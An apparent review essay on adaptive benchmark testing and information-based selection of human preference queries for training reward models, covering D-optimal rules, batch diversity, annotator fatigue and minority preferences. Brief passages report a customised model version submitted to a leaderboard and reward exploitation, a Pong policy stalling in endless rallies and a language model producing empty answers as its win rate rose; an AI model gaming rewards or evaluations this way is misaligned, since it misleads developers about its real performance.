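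A replayable log contains everything needed to repeat the selection: the exact model version, the item parameters, the random seed, each item and answer in order, and the reason for stopping. An outsider can rerun the procedure on the recorded answers and check that it selects the same items and produces the same score. This shows whether the evaluator followed the procedure, but not whether the procedure is sensible or the item parameters are right.

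The Llama 4 case shows why the model version matters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had submitted a version customised to appeal to human voters, and it released more than 2,000 battles for public review. Arena now requires companies that show a model there before its official release to confirm in writing that the version shown and the version released are identical.

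Publishing full logs would expose the items, as Kaplan's employees exposed items from the GRE. An evaluator with a private item bank can instead show the logs to an independent auditor, or publish them after retiring the items. Anyone with the votes can recalculate Arena's ranking, but they need the prompts to check whether some models got easier questions or more questions of a kind they had trained on.

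Several of the remedies for human candidates serve no purpose for a model. A model does not need easier items to raise its morale, a gentle start, or the chance to return to a skipped question. Evaluators usually run each item separately, so a bad start does not discourage it. Evaluators should instead explain the selection rule to developers and buyers.

The problem of slow questions does carry over to AI evaluation. Many tests limit the tokens a model may use per answer, and a model that reasons at length can reach the limit before giving a correct answer. If strong models receive harder items that need longer reasoning, the limit affects them most, as the time limit did strong examinees on the GRE. An evaluator can detect this by recording which answers were cut off and rerunning those items with a higher limit.

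## Selecting preference queries by information

Training a reward model can take tens of thousands of human comparisons. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that 100,000 comparisons of text summaries, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. Comparing short video clips is much cheaper. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), people took three to five seconds to compare two clips of one to two seconds each. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 such comparisons cost about $36, not much more than the $25 spent on the accompanying computing. Choosing queries carefully therefore saves the most when each answer takes a long time or needs an expert.

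### One round of querying

The experiments of Shen and colleagues show what a round involves:

1. Draw 500 prompts and take ten outputs for each from a language model. Pairing outputs to the same prompt gives 500 × 45 = 22,500 possible comparisons, and 20,000 of these become candidates.
2. Compute the features of each prompt and output with a language model. A small neural network turns them into a reward.
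3. Use the current reward model to predict the answer to each candidate comparison and to estimate how uncertain the predicted reward difference is.
4. Score the candidates and select between 125 and 1,000 of them.
5. Collect the answers.
6. Retrain the reward model on all answers so far, and start again.

Retraining on 10,000 answers takes a few minutes, far less time than people need to give them. A developer can therefore retrain after each small batch of answers. Under D-optimal selection, smaller batches produced better reward models from the same number of answers.

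### D-optimal selection on the last layer

There are far too many combinations to find, in practice, exactly which 125 of 20,000 comparisons would most increase the determinant of the information matrix, so Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They calculate the information matrix M for the whole candidate pool, with every pair given a weight of 1, and work out how fast the determinant falls when one pair's weight is reduced. This rate is proportional to p(1 − p)d′M⁻¹d, the same expression as for adding a single comparison, except that M now covers the whole pool. They then select the pairs with the highest values. Because the procedure scores each pair separately, it can select two nearly identical pairs, although the second adds little information.

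Shen and colleagues tested this with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared two D-optimal versions with six other rules, including random selection. The reward models ranked 500 outputs per test prompt and picked the best one. The D-optimal versions did best on both tasks and varied less between runs. The paper shows this lead in learning curves but doesn't report how many queries it saved.

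Existing reward models answered all of these queries in place of human annotators, so the results leave out some of the effort a query would take a person. For example, every rule became more efficient when it could also compare outputs from different prompts. A reward model makes these comparisons as easily as any others, but a person would probably be slower and less consistent when asked whether a good recipe is better than a good poem.

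Some developers cannot retrain between queries, so they have to plan all the queries in advance. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, plan queries this way to adapt an image generator to one user's taste. They assume the user is equally likely to choose any of the options. For pairs, this fixes p(1 − p) at 0.25, so the plan depends only on the features. They report that their method needed fewer queries than random selection in experiments, some of which used GPT-4.1-mini in place of the user.

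### Queries about undecided preferences

D-optimal selection tries to estimate all the weights precisely, but a developer may only need to know which output people prefer. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore look at where the confidence interval for each reward difference lies. If the whole interval is above zero, the preferred output is already clear, however wide the interval is. Their rule selects the pair with the largest value of

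half-width of the interval − size of the estimated difference

This is how far the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. In the following example, the interval's half-width is two standard errors, and the D-optimal score is p(1 − p) times the variance of the estimated difference.

| Pair | Estimated difference | Interval | D-optimal score | Half-width minus difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
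| A | 2.00 | 0.50 to 3.50 | 0.059 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.50 to 1.10 | 0.039 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.15 |

D-optimal selection chooses pair A, although it is already clear which output in that pair is preferred. Uncertainty sampling, a common rule that picks the pair closest to a predicted tie, chooses pair C, whose reward difference is already known quite precisely. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses pair B.

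The saving can be large when most preferences are clear and a few are close. Suppose there are 100 pairs, 99 with a true reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1, and an answer about one pair reveals nothing about the others. A rule that always queries the widest interval spreads its queries over all the pairs until it has settled the closest one. For d pairs and a smallest difference of ε, it needs about d/ε² answers, or 10,000 here. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about d + 1/ε², or 200. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

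But half of those 200 answers go to the closest pair, where choosing the wrong output would lower the reward by only 0.1. The rule is therefore better suited to a developer who wants every pair in the right order than to one who just wants good outputs. If two outputs were exactly tied, the rule would keep querying that pair indefinitely, and the theory assumes there are no ties.

Another limitation is that the theory guarantees the confidence intervals only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of queries. Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm, which has a proven limit on the number of queries, deals with this restriction by asking the annotators all its selected queries again at the end.

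Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on recorded human choices between chatbot answers, using fixed features from a 2-billion-parameter language model and training only a linear last layer. Over 50 runs with batches of 50 queries, the rule predicted held-out choices better than random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal selection and two other rules. D-optimal selection did well early and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight new outputs, the rule again did best on average, but some of the confidence intervals for its lead included zero.

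Recorded choices contain real human error and disagreement, but they do not include the time people would spend on the selected queries. A procedure that uses them can also select only pairs that someone has already compared.

### Tracking uncertainty with a Kalman filter

A Bayesian method keeps track of all the reward models that are still plausible, rather than a single fitted one. A simple approximation is an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points. Suppose that, for each of two pairs, the ensemble's average predicted probability that the first option is preferred is 50 per cent. For one pair, every network predicts 50 per cent, so the answer will not help to choose between the networks. For the other, half the networks predict 90 per cent and half predict 10, so the answer is strong evidence about which half is right. The mutual information is 0 for the first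 pair and 0.37 nats for the second, but uncertainty sampling treats them alike.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, replace the ensemble with a Kalman filter, which corrects a running estimate after each new measurement. The filter stores uncertainty about the weights as a covariance matrix, which would have 25 million entries for a network with 5,000 weights. So they let the weights vary along only 200 directions, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries. To find these directions, they briefly train the network on eight answered queries and record how its weights move.

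With a single direction, let m be the current estimate and v its variance. The predicted preference is p, the answer y is 1 or 0, h is the rate at which p changes with the weight, and s is the assumed noise variance of an answer. The update is

new m = m + (y − p) × vh / (h²v + s)

new v = vs / (h²v + s)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, h is p(1 − p)d, so h is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and d is 2. The variance of such an evenly balanced answer is 0.25. If the current variance v is 1 and the noise variance s is set to 0.25, the new variance is 0.5, the same as Fisher information gives. Zhou and Biyik set s to 0.07 for all answers, which gives a new variance of 0.22 and makes the filter more certain after an even comparison than the Bradley-Terry model justifies. Zhou and Biyik found the filter's performance sensitive to the noise settings.

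The procedure chooses a query by drawing 100 reward models from the filter's distribution and selecting the pair with the highest mutual information. Zhou and Biyik tested it on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or twirling a pen with a robotic hand. Each run used 60 queries, and 5 to 15 per cent of the simulated answers were wrong.

Each method's score measured how well it predicted answers over the whole run. Selecting queries by information raised the ensemble's score by 0.12 but the filter's by only 0.01, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). With selected queries, the filter still scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. The filter with random queries must therefore have scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with selected ones, so the better way of learning from answers contributed more than the better queries. The filter also trained about five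 times as fast.

Zhou and Biyik tested five methods on recorded answers from crowd workers, and none did better with selected queries than with random ones. None predicted the answers well either, probably because the workers had different preferences.

### The record against random queries

Early work on reward learning also found mixed results. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. By Gleave and Irving's count, this was more efficient than choosing queries at random in about three quarters of the robot and game tasks, but it made performance worse in some. Those tests used simulated answers. In separate runs, human answers were between half as useful and fully as useful as simulated ones on most of the robot tasks.

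The benefit can also depend on how many answers the reward model has already been trained on. In one control task in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), selection by disagreement always beat random selection, but by more when the ensemble started with 50 answers than with 25 or 100. This is probably because 25 answers were too few to measure disagreement well, while 100 were already enough to train a good reward model.

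Gleave and Irving applied information-based query selection to a language model with 417 million parameters, using recorded human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. For each query, they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human choice for the one that the selection rule rated most informative. After 4,096 answers, none of the three rules they tested produced a significantly more accurate model than random selection.

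A more recent negative result concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied DPO to models of up to 7 billion parameters, with other models as judges. The main measure was the win rate, the share of cases in which the judge preferred a model's output after DPO to its output before. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, random queries led to higher win rates than selected ones for all three models tested, for example 0.85 against 0.66 for Qwen3-1.7B.

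This result is weak evidence about D-optimal selection, because Oh and colleagues tested a very different rule. Their rule picks prompts on which the language model is uncertain, and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. In the example above, it would favour pair A, whose answer is the most predictable. Shen and colleagues also tested a largest-difference rule, and D-optimal selection beat it.

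Selecting queries did help Oh and colleagues in one respect, by preserving accuracy on standard benchmarks. When they trained Gemma-2B with a safety-focused reward model as judge, Gemma-2B's accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random queries but stayed level with selected ones. That average covers three runs with widely different results, so one of them probably collapsed.

Selection took about 20 times as long per training cycle, 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time matters if the judge is a cheap model, but three more minutes of computing per cycle matters little if people need five minutes for each comparison.

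| Study | Source of answers | Task | Queries | Selected against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated | Robots and games | 700 or 5,500 | Better in most tasks, worse in some |
| Gleave and Irving | Recorded human choices | Summaries | 4,096 | No significant difference |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward models | Chatbot answers | Batches of 125 to 1,000 | Better |
| Zhao and Jun | Recorded human choices | Chatbot answers | Batches of 50 | Better |
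| Zhou and Biyik, Kalman filter | Simulated | Robots and mazes | 60 | No significant difference |
| Zhou and Biyik, Kalman filter | Recorded human choices | Robots and mazes | 60 | No better |
| Oh and colleagues | Models as judges | Chatbot answers | About 10,000 | No consistent gain |

The results of recent tests on language models are therefore mixed. The positive results come from reward models trained on fixed features, while the negative one comes from training the language model itself with a different selection rule. None of the comparisons in the table collected new human answers to the queries a rule selected, so the saving in human time has not been measured.

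### Why the gains can disappear

One likely cause is poor uncertainty estimates. Gleave and Irving tested their ensemble's estimates against a reward model trained on all the human data, which they treated as the truth. The correlation between the ensemble's estimated uncertainty and its actual error was at most 0.36. They suspect the networks were too similar because all started from the same pretrained language model. Training several language models separately would produce more varied ensembles but would take much more computation.

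Uncertainty sampling also cannot distinguish between uncertainty about what the reward model has not yet learned and uncertainty that comes from disagreement among people. In a simulation by Zhao and Jun, 40 of 100 pairs had closely matched options that differed in almost the same way from pair to pair. Uncertainty sampling used most of its queries on these pairs, gained little information about the other 60, and did much worse than random selection.

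D-optimal selection treats the last layer's features as fixed, but retraining changes the layers that produce them, so the information matrix may no longer fit the network after a batch. This may be one reason why small batches worked better for Shen and colleagues. The underlying language model stayed fixed in their tests and in Zhao and Jun's, so the gains may be smaller when developers train the whole model.

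The features can also leave out something that people care about. Suppose they do not record whether a cited source exists. Two answers that differ only in this then have identical features, so d is zero and the rule assigns the pair no information. Random selection would sometimes include such a pair, and a person's choice between the two answers could help the network learn the missing feature if its lower layers are also trained.

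Finally, a reward model can be accurate on the selected pairs but wrong about the outputs that matter later. The policy, the model trained to earn high reward, moves towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, and these may be very unlike the outputs in the selected pairs. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, the language model ended up producing only empty answers while its win rate rose above 0.70.

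Even a real improvement in the reward model may not lead to a better policy. Zhou and Biyik's methods differed clearly in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies trained on the resulting reward models performed about equally well.

A developer can reduce this mismatch by continuing to query during training and drawing the candidates from the policy's latest outputs. A V-optimal selection rule can also target those outputs. But Oh and colleagues suspect that the latest outputs are so informative that choosing among them at random does almost as well.

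What a query shows may matter more than how it is selected. In a control task in *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large was only modestly better than choosing at random, while the length of behaviour shown in each query made a much larger difference. Christiano and colleagues had also found that longer clips helped more per comparison but less per frame.

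## Keeping preference queries varied, answerable and representative

Choosing preference queries for the information they provide can cause problems much like those in adaptive school tests. The table lists each testing problem with its closest counterpart in reward learning, a possible remedy and the kind of evidence behind that remedy.

| Problem in school tests | Counterpart in reward learning | Possible remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
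|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced content | Too few kinds of prompt | Quotas by prompt type | Argument, with indirect support from robot simulations |
| Overused items | Near-duplicate queries in a batch | Clustering, determinantal point processes | Robot simulations |
| Overused items | A few people answer most queries | Caps per annotator | Argument only |
| Perceived unfairness | Tiring or baffling questions | Easier queries, explanations | Small user studies, mostly with robots |
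| Perceived unfairness | Groups whose preferences are seldom asked for | Choosing annotators for diversity | Text classification experiments |

Educational tests limit how often each item is used mainly because items can leak. Leaks rarely matter for preference queries, because an annotator who hears about a pair of outputs in advance has no correct answer to memorise.

### Quotas by type of prompt

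School tests need content quotas so that candidates' scores are comparable. A developer usually trains a single reward model, so quotas instead make sure that the model learns from every kind of prompt for which it will later score responses.

Suppose a developer can ask 100 queries about two kinds of prompt, coding and medical advice. Answers to coding prompts differ more in their features, so a coding query adds 1 to the information about a weight, while a medical query adds only 0.25. The information about each weight starts at 1. If the two kinds of prompt depend on separate weights, each coding query makes the next one less valuable, and D-optimal selection divides the queries almost equally, about 52 coding to 48 medical. If both kinds depend on the same weight, it selects only coding queries.

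Asking only about coding does no harm if people judge coding and medical answers by the same standard. But if they want brevity in code and thoroughness in medical advice, the reward model will favour medical answers that are too short. The information matrix cannot reveal this problem, because it takes the features as given. A quota for medical questions would supply the missing comparisons, but the reward model can use them only if it can learn a separate standard for medicine.

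The relaxed quota method or a shadow test can enforce such quotas, as in a benchmark. Each type's quota can reasonably start at its expected share of use, with a minimum for rare types where a bad answer could do serious harm.

This case for quotas rests on argument. The closest measured evidence comes from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), which simulated a robot arm that learned first from demonstrations and then from preference queries. The demonstrations taught most features of the task well, such as the distance to keep from a laptop, but taught one or two badly. The paper's method discards what the demonstrations suggested about the badly taught features, so that information-based selection focuses on them. Averaged over 20 combinations of tasks and features, it scored 13 per cent higher than standard selection after five queries and 11 per cent higher after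 ten.

The simulations also showed that queries can become too narrow. In one condition, the simulated person judged each pair only by the badly taught features. When there was only one such feature, performance rose quickly and then fell, because the answers kept raising that feature's estimated weight but gave no information about how to balance it against the others. A developer who finds a weakness on medical prompts might therefore use mostly medical queries at first and then return to a mixture of topics.

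### Redundant queries in a batch

A developer who selects queries in batches chooses each batch before seeing any of its answers. A method that scores each query separately, like Shen and colleagues' shortcut, can therefore fill a batch with near-copies of one comparison.

The cost of a duplicate depends on how much the developer already knows. Let v be p(1 − p)d′M⁻¹d, the proportion by which a comparison raises the determinant of the information matrix. Once the comparison is in the batch, the value of an identical one is

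v / (1 + v)

If v is 1, as it might be at the start, the duplicate is worth half as much as the original. If v is 0.05, the duplicate is worth 0.048, almost as much as the original, because a second noisy answer to the same question is still useful. But each further copy is worth less, and in a batch of 100 identical comparisons that each start at 0.05, the last is worth only 0.008.

Because this calculation uses predicted answers rather than real ones, a developer can build a batch one query at a time and update the matrix after each choice, though this takes more computing. Capping the number of pairs per prompt is even simpler. Ten outputs to one prompt form 45 pairs, but only nine of the reward differences are independent, and the other 36 follow from those nine.

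Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, compared several ways to keep a batch varied. They first reduced 500,000 candidate queries to the 200 most informative, then chose ten. Checking every possible batch of ten would have meant evaluating about 2 × 10¹⁶ combinations, so they used approximations:

- Greedy selection takes the ten queries with the most information and ignores similarity.
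- Medoid selection sorts the 200 queries into ten clusters and takes the most central query of each. A variant first discards all but the outermost queries.
- Successive elimination finds the two most similar queries, deletes the less informative one, and repeats this until ten are left.
- A determinantal point process is a random way of choosing a set in which similar items rarely appear together.

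In the simplest version of the last method, the probability of selecting a batch of two queries is proportional to

q₁²q₂²(1 − s²)

where q₁ and q₂ are the information in each query and s is their similarity, from 0 for unrelated queries to 1 for identical ones. Suppose query 1 has an information of 0.50, query 2 has 0.48 and query 3 has 0.30. The first two are near-copies, with a similarity of 0.95, and the third has a similarity of 0.20 to both.

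| Batch | q₁²q₂² | 1 − s² | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries 1 and 2 | 0.058 | 0.098 | 12% |
| Queries 1 and 3 | 0.023 | 0.960 | 46% |
| Queries 2 and 3 | 0.021 | 0.960 | 42% |

Greedy selection would take queries 1 and 2. Biyik and colleagues approximated the most probable batch by repeatedly adding the query that raises the determinant most, which is faster than drawing a batch at random from these probabilities. In the example, this gives query 1 and then query 3.

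They tested the methods on five simulated tasks, including driving and reaching for an object, with 100 random reward functions per task and 60 to 90 queries each. The determinantal method learned fastest in four tasks and successive elimination in the fifth. Overall, greedy selection came last, behind both clustering methods. Redundant queries therefore slowed learning more than the small loss of information that variety requires.

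Generating queries in batches took about 3 seconds per query, compared with 36 to 146 seconds when generating them one at a time. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may look biased, because their one-at-a-time method also had to construct each query from scratch. The simulated users never made mistakes. Ten real people later taught the system with successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving, but that study tested no other selection method.

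It is uncertain whether the ranking holds for language models. These tasks had only a few hand-picked features, whereas a language model's outputs have thousands. Two queries may look dissimilar because of differences in style that are unrelated to what people prefer. The argument for avoiding duplicates still applies, but the methods need to be compared again on language models.

### Questions that people can answer

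A query can be informative in theory and still be a poor question if the person has no clear preference. Suppose a developer has two equally likely hypotheses about what a person wants, and each gives a probability that the person will prefer the first option. The mutual information between the answer and the hypotheses is the developer's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty, measured here in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

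| Query | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Average prediction | Developer's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| D | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling treats A, B and C alike, just as it treated the two pairs in the ensemble example alike, although B is by far the most informative. B is also easy to answer, since a person would have a clear preference under either hypothesis. D is easy to answer too, but the developer already knows what the answer will be.

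*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) applied this measure to teaching robots. The popular rule at the time, volume removal, scored a query by how many incorrect hypotheses an answer was expected to rule out. For two options, the score is 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average prediction, so queries A, B and C all get the maximum of 0.5. So does a query that shows the same robot movement twice. In practice, the rule might select a query about whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

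Fifteen people compared the two rules in simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 did so with a physical robot. In each experiment, participants answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated how easy each choice was on a seven-point scale, and gave higher ratings to questions from mutual information in all three settings (p < 0.005). In both simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

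The study is now mainly of historical interest because it shows an advantage over a rule with a known defect rather than over random queries. In its simulations, choosing queries by mutual information led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing them at random. Zhou and Biyik have since extended the method to neural networks, but the selected queries were no better than random ones on answers from real crowd workers (see the previous section).

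Mutual information also stops favouring easy questions as learning progresses. Once the reward model is fairly certain, the mutual information of a query is about half of p(1 − p) times the variance of the estimated reward difference. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when both answers are equally likely, so the rule increasingly favours close comparisons. Candidates taking adaptive school tests similarly find that the questions never become easy.

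Zhao and Jun's rule favours close comparisons by design, and these are hard for annotators to judge. If the true reward difference is 0.1, an annotator picks the worse output 47.5 per cent of the time, so finding out which output is better takes many answers that feel like guesses.

Another solution is to let annotators say that two options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that people notice. If δ = 1, a person who values both options equally would choose "about equal" 46 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if the rewards differed by 3. In simulations, the extra answer reduced mistakes and sped up learning, even when δ was unknown.

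They also derived a stopping rule, which subtracts a penalty from the information in each query and stops when the result is negative for every query. The penalty can include the time an answer takes or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. This matters for language models because mutual information may not capture how hard a comparison is. For example, two long legal arguments may differ clearly in quality and still take an hour to compare.

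### How people experience selected queries

A question can also mislead people about what the system has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot that already knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. In the most informative query, the robot may carry the dishes low and stack them in one option, and carry them high without stacking them in the other. Someone watching will conclude that the robot hasn't learned to stack.

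Their method therefore adds a second term to the mutual information. This term is larger when the movements in a query resemble what the robot has learned and vary only in what it is unsure about. Ten people taught a robot three tasks, once with this method and once with mutual information alone, answering eight questions each time. The participants found the combined method's questions easier to answer and more revealing. How well they thought the learned behaviour matched their preferences did not differ significantly between the two methods, though ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

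In a second study with ten new participants, Habibian and colleagues secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. With the combined method, participants recognised that the robot had learned the other two preferences but not this one. With mutual information alone, they were unsure about all three.

A more direct approach is to tell people what a query is about. In a study by Merker and colleagues, 12 participants taught a simulated robot to carry a coffee mug, with and without a sentence naming the feature the robot was unsure about. The explanation improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), made the queries easier to answer (p = 0.002) and reduced perceived workload (p = 0.002). But participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their overall rankings showed no clear preference among the conditions. One participant "liked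 balancing" the features without guidance.

The study's design favoured explanations in two ways. The researchers gave participants a list of goals, and the explanation always named the right feature. Annotators who judge chatbot answers, however, are supposed to supply their own preferences. Telling them to concentrate on politeness could make it seem more important than they think it is.

Habibian and colleagues' remedy is also likely to matter less for most language models. A person teaching a household robot needs to know when it is ready to use, but a paid annotator who judges a few hundred of 100,000 pairs has little use for this information. It may be more useful to someone adapting an assistant to their own taste.

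Fatigue is a more general problem. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts compared an ordinary pairwise interface with one that shows many behaviours at once. One expert called the pairwise version "slightly boring and repetitive". All but one found the group version efficient, but it demanded more mental effort. For *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 people supplied 42,235 comparisons of images of public spaces, an average of about 2,350 each. Rating six criteria at once tired them, and reducing the number to three improved engagement.

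Tiredness affects the data as well as the people. The Bradley-Terry model can represent an annotator's consistency with a factor β:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The information from one comparison is then β²p(1 − p)dd′. If fatigue lowers β from 1 to 0.7, an answer about two evenly matched outputs provides only about half as much information. Fatigue can therefore cancel part of the gain from selecting harder questions. None of these studies measured how much of the gain is lost.

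### Choosing who answers

Unlike a school, a developer can choose both the query and the person who answers it. According to *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), many procedures first pick the most useful query, then send it to the annotator estimated to perform best on it. Liu and colleagues describe methods that use D-optimal design to choose the conversation and the annotator together.

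Such a rule will send most queries to a few annotators, just as maximum-information selection overuses a few items. In the formula above, an annotator's consistency β has the same role as an item's discrimination in a school test. For evenly matched outputs, an annotator with a β of 2 provides four times as much information per answer as one with a β of 1.

When a few annotators answer most of the queries, the reward model learns the tastes of those few people. Suppose one of ten annotators answers half of the queries and the other nine share the rest equally. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives 3.6, so the average of their tastes is only as representative as that of 3.6 annotators with equal shares. Capping each person's share would limit this problem and spread the workload. The case for caps is based only on reasoning, but they are easy to add.

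Some developers may prefer to send some comparisons to a language model. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) treats choosing between a human and a model as part of annotator selection, along with choosing a particular person, such as someone who represents a minority. However, if the model is given all the easy comparisons, people are left with only hard ones.

### Whether selection silences minorities

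Choosing reliable annotators can exclude a minority's preferences if the developer measures reliability by agreement with others. Suppose that, on some kind of question, 80 per cent of annotators prefer the first option nine times out of ten, and the other 20 per cent prefer the second just as often. Both groups are equally consistent, since an annotator in either would answer the same question the same way twice 82 per cent of the time. But the majority give the majority's preferred answer 90 per cent of the time and the minority only 10 per cent, so the minority appear to be the least reliable annotators.

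Removing them also makes the reward model overconfident. With everyone included, 74 per cent of answers favour the first option, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.05. Without the minority, the difference rises to 2.20, although a fifth of people still disagree. A developer can avoid this mistake by measuring reliability by how consistently annotators answer repeated questions, instead of how often they agree with others. This would still identify careless annotators, whose removal improves the data.

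*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says that every developer must decide whether annotators should be representative and whether to remove those who give unexpected answers. Developers make these decisions very differently, and in their technical reports they often justify their choices only partly or not at all.

Selecting queries by information can also favour minorities if the reward model has separate weights for each group. Suppose 90 per cent of people belong to one group and 10 per cent to another, and all answers are equally informative. The table shows how 100 queries would be divided between the groups.

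| Rule | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators chosen at random | 90 | 10 |
| D-optimal selection | 50 | 50 |
| V-optimal selection, weighted by group size | 75 | 25 |

With random selection, the developer knows much less about the minority's preferences, so the next answer from that group is more informative. Even V-optimal selection gives the minority two and a half times its share. If the reward model uses one set of weights for everybody, neither rule can reveal that a group is missing. Additional minority answers would then only shift a compromise between the two groups.

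The best experimental evidence comes from text classification. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to predict people's judgements, and asked one selected annotator about each text. In one dataset, 172 annotators had judged whether a chatbot's answers were safe, and each conversation had 73 judgements on average. The table shows the distance between predicted and actual judgements, where zero is a perfect match. The last column covers the 10% of annotators whose judgements the model predicted worst.

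| Annotator selected for each text | All judgements combined | Average annotator | Worst-predicted tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.100 | 0.186 | 0.453 |
| Most inclined to give the rarest answer | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.450 |
| Least familiar with similar texts | 0.103 | 0.186 | 0.447 |
| Least similar to the other annotators | 0.142 | 0.203 | 0.370 |
| All available annotators | 0.112 | 0.191 | 0.425 |

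Choosing the most unusual annotator reduced the error for the worst-predicted tenth by 18 per cent, but increased the error across all judgements by 42 per cent. The error for the worst-predicted tenth was even lower than when everyone was asked. The other two rules barely differed from random choice on these measures.

The gain was smaller in a second dataset, where about four people had judged the moral content of each text. The same rule lowered the error for the worst-predicted tenth only from 0.247 to 0.243. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that the approach needs a large and diverse pool of annotators.

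These results show that a developer can shift accuracy from the majority to a minority by choosing who answers. They do not show that selecting the most reliable annotators harms minorities, because none of the rules selected annotators for reliability. The results also cover only predicted judgements, so any effect on a reward model, or on the language model trained with it, is still an inference.

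A developer who wants quotas for annotators must also decide which groups to count. Van der Meer and colleagues cite evidence that demographic traits alone do not capture differences of opinion, and compare annotators by their earlier judgements instead. That works only after people have answered some queries, so a practical compromise is to recruit widely, give everyone a varied first batch, and use those answers to find the groups whose preferences the reward model predicts badly.

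## Checking whether adaptive selection earns its place

Adaptive selection needs calibrated items, extra software and often more time, so a developer should compare it with simpler methods before relying on it. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* makes this comparison for an agent at Meta that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's developers keep changing its models, prompts and tools, and test the updated versions on a benchmark of 519 questions, which takes about three hours to run in full.

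### Four methods on one production agent

The researchers collected 574 runs of the benchmark over 52 days. They calibrated on the 287 runs from the first 28 days and tested on the 287 later ones. This matches real use, where only past runs are available for calibration. A random split would probably have put nearly identical versions of the agent in both the calibration and test sets.

They compared four ways to shorten a run:

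- Random sampling draws questions at random and reports the pass rate.
- Caching skips questions that nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the previous seven days, and reuses the usual result.
- A fixed subset gives every run the same questions. The best version overall sorts the questions by difficulty, divides them into equal groups and takes the middle question of each.
- Adaptive testing selects questions by information, then predicts the remaining answers with the p-IRT estimator.

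The table shows the average error in the estimated full-benchmark score, in percentage points. Caching is missing because it has no set number of questions.

| Questions run | Random | Fixed, sorted by difficulty | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 | 3.90 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
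| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

With 20 or 50 questions, adaptive testing that models a single ability did worse than random selection. It chooses the questions whose difficulty is closest to the ability estimate. Runs of the same agent have similar abilities, so most of them probably got nearly the same medium-difficulty questions, which provide little information about how the runs would do on easy and hard ones. The fixed subset always includes easy, medium and hard questions.

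Modelling several abilities and selecting questions by D-optimality removed this weakness and gave the lowest error at every test length. A team that tried only the one-ability version with 20 questions would have rejected adaptive testing, and a team that tried only 200 questions would have seen almost no difference from a fixed subset.

Caching gave poor estimates of scores. When it ran 69 per cent of the questions, its error was 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for a random sample of about the same size. But it ranked the runs well, probably because outdated results shifted all the scores in a similar direction.

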